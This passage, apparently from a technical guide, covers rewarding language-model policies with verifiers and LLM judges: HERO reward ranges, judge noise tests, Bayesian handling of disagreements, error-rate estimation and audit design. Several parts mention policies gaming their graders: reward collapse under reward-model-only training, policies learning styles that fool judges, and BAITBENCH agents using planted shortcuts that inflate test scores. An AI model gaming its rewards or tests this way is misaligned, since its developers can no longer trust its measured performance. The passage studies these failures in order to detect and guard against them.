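| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |

The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted more of the correct answers but also a third of the wrong ones. It was better at ranking answers to the same problem. On rollouts from one training step, with the verifier's verdicts as labels, the median AUROC within a group was 0.92, but in 13.7% of groups the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance.

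HERO keeps the rewards of rejected answers between −α and α and those of accepted answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. Within each set, the lowest reward-model score gets the bottom of the range, the highest gets the top, and the rest fall proportionally in between. With α = β = 0.05, five invented answers would get these rewards:

| Verifier | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage under GRPO |
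|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 8 | 1.05 | +1.32 |
| Accepts | 5 | 0.95 | +1.12 |
| Rejects | 7 | 0.05 | −0.71 |
| Rejects | 4 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| Rejects | 1 | −0.05 | −0.91 |

Under HERO, the rejected answer with a score of 7 stays below the accepted one with a score of 5. The SWE-RM formula in software repair also keeps finished failures below successes, but HERO uses much narrower ranges and stretches the scores to fill them. Keeping rejected answers below accepted ones protects against a reward model that gives wrong answers high scores, but it also means HERO can't correct a false rejection. If the answer with a score of 7 was correct, its advantage is still negative, whereas a cascade could have given it the full reward.

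If the verifier rejects every answer, the reward model alone determines the update. Tiny differences in the reward model's scores can then cause a full-sized update, as with SWE-RM. Scores of 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 would give the same advantages as 7, 4 and 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A smaller α doesn't help, because it shrinks the score differences and the standard deviation by the same factor.

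Tao and colleagues also give more weight to prompts whose reward-model scores vary more. Their formula multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by this weight, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the weight too. But they call the method "advantage reweighting", so they may apply the weight after the division.

### What happens without the limits

Training on the reward model alone collapsed on problems that the verifier couldn't check. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. Training on problems that the verifier could check did not collapse.

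Simply adding the two rewards didn't cause a collapse in the reported results, but it brought little or no benefit. With equal weights and raw scores, the rejected answer in the example would score higher (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7 = 3.5) than the second accepted answer (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0). Tao and colleagues tried three weights, and the best result was 58.7 on easily checked benchmarks and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that are hard to check. The verifier alone reached 58.3 and 61.0, and HERO reached 62.0 and 73.2.

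The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or a mixture of the two. The scores are averages over four easy-to-check benchmarks and two hard-to-check ones. For the hard-to-check benchmarks, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the answer key.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
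| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO also had the best average in all six comparisons when the policy being trained was a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference. Ranking only the rejected answers helped more than ranking only the accepted ones, probably because many groups contain no accepted answer.

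The size of the lead is less certain. Tao and colleagues tested several ranges on the same benchmarks they use for the comparison, and their main results use the best range for each kind of data. On the mixed problems, α = 0.05 gave 56.4 on the easily checked benchmarks, about the same as the verifier's 56.1. The reward model's four scores on these benchmarks are also identical for the hard and mixed problems, which looks like a copying error. One of them is 79.6 on MATH500, so it must come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

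HERO needs a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers, because a wrong answer it accepts gets a reward of at least 0.95, whatever the reward model's score. Tao and colleagues tested HERO only in mathematics.

### Separating a judge's signal from its noise

An LLM judge can also give different scores to the same answer when asked twice. Thomson, a Thomson Reuters language model for legal, tax and journalistic work, was trained partly with LLM judges. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a judge's scores differ more between answers than they do when it scores one answer repeatedly.

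The judge scores several answers to each prompt several times. The noise is the variance of the repeated scores for one answer, averaged over all answers. The spread is the variance between answers to the same prompt when each has only one score, as in training. Since the spread contains the noise as well as any real differences,

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = spread / noise − 1

Suppose two judges each score the same three answers twice:

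| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8, 6 | 8, 8 |
| Answer B | 5, 7 | 6, 6 |
| Answer C | 6, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Noise | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Expected spread with one score each | 2.0 | 4.33 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0 | 2.3 |

The first judge's average scores of 7, 6 and 5 could differ because of noise alone, so they may not rank the answers correctly. Testing this requires many prompts, because an estimate from three answers is very noisy.

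Chen and colleagues use the ratio to reject judge setups before training. They compare different models, prompts, amounts of reasoning and numbers of criteria per call, and drop setups whose apparent differences between answers are mostly noise. They don't try to maximize the ratio.

Repeated scores of the same output can vary a lot. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of versions, but the set of top-scoring versions stayed the same for only 16 tables. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.3% agreement between repeated verdicts on whether a solution met each rubric item. Narrow yes-or-no questions may be easier to answer consistently, though the second test used only ten solutions.

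Even a judge with no noise is useless if it gives every answer the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often two answers in a group tie and how often all of them do. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but the policy can still learn from the group. A low tie rate doesn't show that a judge is useful, because random noise also breaks ties. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that if a judge's score is multiplied by a verifier's result from running each answer, and the judge gives the whole group the same score, the ranking depends only on the verifier's result.

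The Thomson test can find random errors but not systematic ones. A judge that always scores longer answers higher could have an excellent ratio while training the policy to write padding. Chen and colleagues say that the ratio doesn't show whether a judge agrees with experts, so they also compare its scores with expert preferences. They found that the ratio tended to predict whether a reward would rise during training, but a reward also rises when a policy learns to exploit its judge.

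## Deciding which source to trust when they disagree

When a verifier and a judge check the same thing and disagree, one of them is wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on their error rates and on how often the policy is right.

### The probability that a disputed answer is correct

The verifier from the first section accepts 86% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, while the judge accepts 95% and 5%. Suppose the verifier rejects an answer that the judge accepts. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.14 × 0.95 = 13.3% of correct answers and 0.995 × 0.05 = 5.0% of wrong ones. For a base rate p, Bayes' rule gives

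probability correct = 0.133 × p / (0.133 × p + 0.050 × (1 − p))

If half of all answers are correct, the probability is 0.73 and the judge is probably right. If only a tenth are correct, it is 0.23 and the verifier is probably right. The break-even point is a base rate of about 27%. The same calculation works for every pair of verdicts:

| Verdicts | Half correct | A tenth correct | Half correct, judge accepts 35% of wrong answers |
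|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Only the verifier accepts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Only the judge accepts | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Both reject | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the case where the policy has learned a style that the judge tends to accept. The verifier and the base rate are the same as in the first column, but an answer that only the judge accepts is now usually wrong. A rule like "believe the judge" that works at the start of a run can therefore fail a few hundred steps later.

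The best source to trust can also change from prompt to prompt, because a batch includes problems that the policy nearly always solves and others that it nearly always fails. The base rate should therefore come from similar problems, not the average over the batch.

A probability above 0.5 that an answer is correct may not justify rewarding it. If rewarding a wrong answer does three times as much damage as failing to reward a correct one, an answer should be rewarded only when that probability is above 0.75. Even the 0.73 in the first column falls just short of this threshold.

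### Why two sources can't reveal their own error rates

All of this requires the error rates, which the two sources' verdicts alone can't determine. The verdicts give four counts, only three of which are independent because the four add up to the total, and there are five unknowns: the base rate, two recalls and two false-accept rates.

As a result, very different error rates can fit the same counts. The first section's counts for these two sources, with half the answers correct, would also fit a perfect verifier and a judge that accepts 94% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones, or a perfect judge and a verifier that accepts 82% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Walter and Irwig warn medical researchers against assuming that one method, such as a senior clinician's diagnosis, is free of error, because this biases the error rates estimated for the others. Here, treating the verifier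 as error-free would triple the judge's apparent false-accept rate.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way around this for medical tests. They apply both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population gives three independent counts, so there are six. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns, because the second population adds only its own base rate. For example, the chance that both sources accept an answer is

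recall₁ × recall₂ × p + false-accept₁ × false-accept₂ × (1 − p)

The method looks for values that fit all the counts at once. In the running example, the set with a tenth correct rules out the perfect verifier. To fit the counts there, the judge would have to accept only 6% of wrong answers, not 16%. (A mirror-image solution, in which "correct" and "wrong" trade places, always fits too, so one also has to assume that the sources do better than chance.)

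The method assumes that the error rates are the same in both populations and that the two sources' errors are independent given correctness. The next table shows what it would estimate if either assumption failed. In the third column, the errors overlap as much as possible. In the fourth, they are independent, but the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers on the harder set instead of 5%.

| | True rate | Estimate if errors overlap | Estimate if the judge is more lenient on the harder set |
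|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's recall | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Verifier's false-accept rate | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Judge's recall | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Judge's false-accept rate | 5% (10% on the harder set in the last column) | 4.5% | 10.6% |

The estimates in both columns fit all six counts exactly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal a violation. In the last column, a change in the judge mostly distorts the estimate for the verifier, which hasn't changed. A big enough violation is detectable. For example, if the judge accepted 35% of wrong answers on the harder set, the equations would put the verifier's Youden index above 2, which is impossible.

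*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on two machine-learning classifiers that predict income, with women and men as the two populations. The intervals for the error rates did not contain the true values. The method also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, about a test for tuberculosis in cattle, estimates that it would take 50,000 samples to measure a recall of 70% to within about 5 points. A training run can produce that many rollouts, so the method's assumptions are a bigger problem than the amount of data it needs.

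Training can violate both assumptions. The natural choices for populations with different base rates are easy and hard problems, or early and late checkpoints, but error rates tend to differ between these. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of the web-agent data from Lù and colleagues, which they did not rerun. In that analysis, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Training also undermines independence, because a policy rewarded for acceptance by both sources learns whatever fools both, which makes their errors correlated.

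### Adding more sources

With three sources, a single population is enough to estimate the error rates, because the eight possible combinations of verdicts give seven independent counts for seven unknowns. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general procedure for estimating observers' error rates when the true answers are unavailable. One can start with the majority verdict on each answer, estimate every source's error rates as if those verdicts were true, use Bayes' rule to turn the rates into a new probability for each answer, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. A source that often contradicts the others then gets less weight.

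In its usual form, this still assumes independent errors, and LLM judges' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

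effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's procedure and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli's reference labels are majority votes of 100 people, and many of the items were chosen because people disagree about them, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. This makes the exact figures less certain, but it hardly explains why nine different models so often pick the same minority answer.

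Even accurate judges can make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

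A program and a language model probably have less in common than two language models do, but they can still share mistakes, such as those caused by a wrong answer key.

### An audit, step by step

The alternative is to label some answers. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, estimates from three judges without any labels became about four times less accurate as the judges' errors grew more dependent, while estimates that used labels for a random tenth of the attempts stayed accurate. An audit for a training run could go like this:

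1. Take a random sample of rollouts from the current checkpoint and score all of them with both sources.
2. Sort them into the four cells of the table (both accept, only the verifier accepts, only the judge accepts, both reject) and draw a random sample from every cell.
3. Shuffle the sampled rollouts and have someone adjudicate them without seeing either verdict, but with more information than the sources had.
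4. Estimate the share of correct answers in each cell, with an interval, and weight the cells by their size to get the error rates.
5. Repeat the audit on later checkpoints.

The extra information in step 3 matters because an adjudicator who sees only what the judge saw may make the same mistake. For mathematics, this information could be an independent solution, and for code, additional tests or the maintainers' patch, which Li's reviewer received. A third LLM judge with no extra information is a poor choice because frontier models share many errors.

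Human adjudicators make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a judge is calibrated on human labels, its measured error rates show how often it disagrees with the person, not how often it is wrong. These rates can be corrected if the person's error rates are known and the person's errors are independent of the judge's. Having a second person label some of the rollouts at least shows how large the problem could be.

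Here is how step 4 might look for the running example with 100 labels per cell:

| Cell | Answers | Correct in the sample | 95% interval | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 4,086 | 100 of 100 | 96–100% | 4,086 |
| Only the verifier accepts | 239 | 90 of 100 | 83–94% | 215 |
| Only the judge accepts | 914 | 73 of 100 | 64–81% | 667 |
| Both reject | 4,761 | 1 of 100 | 0.2–5.4% | 48 |

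The estimates add up to 5,016 correct answers. The judge accepted 4,753 of them, so its estimated recall is 95%. The last row's estimate is the least certain, even though 99 of its 100 labels were the same. That cell is so large that its interval runs from about 9 to about 260 correct answers, and this uncertainty alone puts the judge's recall anywhere between 91% and 96%.

The 400 labels are therefore better divided unequally among the cells. Ameur and colleagues derive a rule for estimating the policy's success rate as precisely as possible: sample each cell with a probability proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of correct answers in it, but never below a fixed minimum. Since q is unknown, it must first be estimated from a small round of labels. In this example, the rule assigns about 170 labels each to the cell where only the judge accepts and the cell where both reject,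 and about 30 to each of the others. Thirty labels are too few for the cell where both accept, because a trick that gets wrong answers past both sources earns full reward. That cell should have a higher minimum.

### Why disagreements are not enough

The two cells where the sources agree contain most of the answers and few of the known problems, but an audit that skips them misses the errors the sources share. Suppose the errors overlap as much as possible. The judge then accepts 675 answers that the verifier rejects, and the verifier never accepts an answer that the judge rejects. An audit of these 675 would find that 450 are correct, but it would miss 250 correct answers that both sources reject and 25 wrong ones that both accept. If the developer assumed that all the agreed verdicts were right, they would estimate recall at 100% for the judge and 91% for the verifier, when the true figures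 are 95% and 86%.

Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical studies comparing two tests usually confirm the disease only in people with at least one positive result, so they can't count the sick people both tests missed. OpenAI's first audit of unit tests had a similar gap because it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed.

The later audits in step 5 are needed because old error rates may not fit the new policy, as Li found with coding agents. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose attempts differed in ways that affected the judge. Correcting all four agents' scores with one fixed set of error rates left errors of up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Using randomly chosen labels for each agent kept every agent's average error below 0.3 points.

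They also warn against recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after every new label and stopping when the result looks decisive. In their simulation, an interval recomputed this way contained the true value at every look only 53.5% of the time. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval built for repeated looks, contained it at every look 99.5% of the time. Its guarantee applies to a fixed agent, so each checkpoint needs a new confidence sequence. These results are mostly from simulated data, and the method has not yet been tested with live judges.

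### Two audits of LLM judges

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the training reward, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs five times as much, graded the finished agent. Both had the reference answers. They agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 cases (97.6%), and the researchers checked the other 28 by hand:

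| Who was wrong | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (cheaper) | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Flash (more expensive) | 0 | 13 | 13 |

When these two judges disagreed, trusting the more expensive one would have been right in 15 of the 28 cases, hardly better than a coin flip. Trusting whichever one accepted the answer would have been right in 24.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the cheap judge is about as capable as the expensive one, which seems right for short answers with a known reference. But the audit of the 28 disagreements doesn't measure how often both judges are wrong together, and the two judges come from the same model family. If both were wrong on 3% of the cases where they agreed, they would share 34 mistakes, more than the total number of disagreements. Wan and colleagues did inspect 100 random verdicts by the expensive judge and report strong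 agreement, but they don't give a number.

The other audit, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), found shared mistakes directly. It gave agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but doesn't work on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each run had used such a shortcut, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs (kappa 0.87).

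The researchers then collected 31 blind human labels, deliberately concentrated on hard cases. Leaving out the unclear ones, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases (76%). The judges agreed in 23 of those cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 (78%), so in this sample a verdict was barely more reliable when both judges agreed on it. An audit of disagreements alone would have covered two cases and missed all five in which both judges contradicted the human label.

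The 78% comes from a tiny sample, with an interval of roughly 58% to 90%, and Prasad and colleagues say it isn't an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. The judges are probably much more accurate on ordinary runs, but a training run that rewards the policy for getting past its judges may produce more and more hard cases.

### Which source to believe by default

Developers often have to choose a source before they have any labels. The argument for the verifier is that, at least in mathematics with short answers, its mistakes are mostly false rejections, which do less harm than false acceptances, and confident prose doesn't change its result.

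This argument is much stronger when the verifier accepts an answer than when it rejects one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a benchmark on which a standard rule-based verifier was right only 67% of the time, mainly because it rejected answers written in a different form from the reference. Half of the responses were correct, so the verifier's Youden index was 0.34.

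Some rules are unreliable even when they accept an answer. Many web-search agents have trained on a score based on the words an answer shares with the reference. Wan and colleagues found that this score gave full credit to an answer that confused the even integers (2ℤ) with the integers modulo 2 (ℤ₂), and zero to "56,000" when the reference was "56000". Agents trained with the cheap judge did substantially better than those trained with this score.

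A calibrated judge is useful because its probability contains more information than a yes-or-no verdict, and Bayes' rule can combine that probability with the verifier's result. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 0.90 chance of being correct, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the verifier rejects it. The verifier rejects 14% of correct answers and 99.5% of wrong ones, so the odds become 9 × 0.14 / 0.995 = 1.27, or a probability of 0.56. If the judge had given the answer a 0.60 chance, the probability would be 0.17, so two answers that the judge considers likely correct and the verifier rejects can deserve different rewards.

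However, about 90% of the current policy's answers that score 0.90 have to be correct, and even the judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated was overconfident on hard problems. Refitting the scores on fresh audit labels can correct them on average, but it can't stop a particular phrase from earning answers a high score whether or not they are right.

A reasonable starting point is to accept what a well-tested verifier accepts and to let a judge overturn its rejections only after an audit of the current policy's answers. Until then, the verifier's rejections should usually stand, unless it rejects so many correct answers that the policy has little to learn from. In that case, the answers that only the judge accepts should be labeled first.
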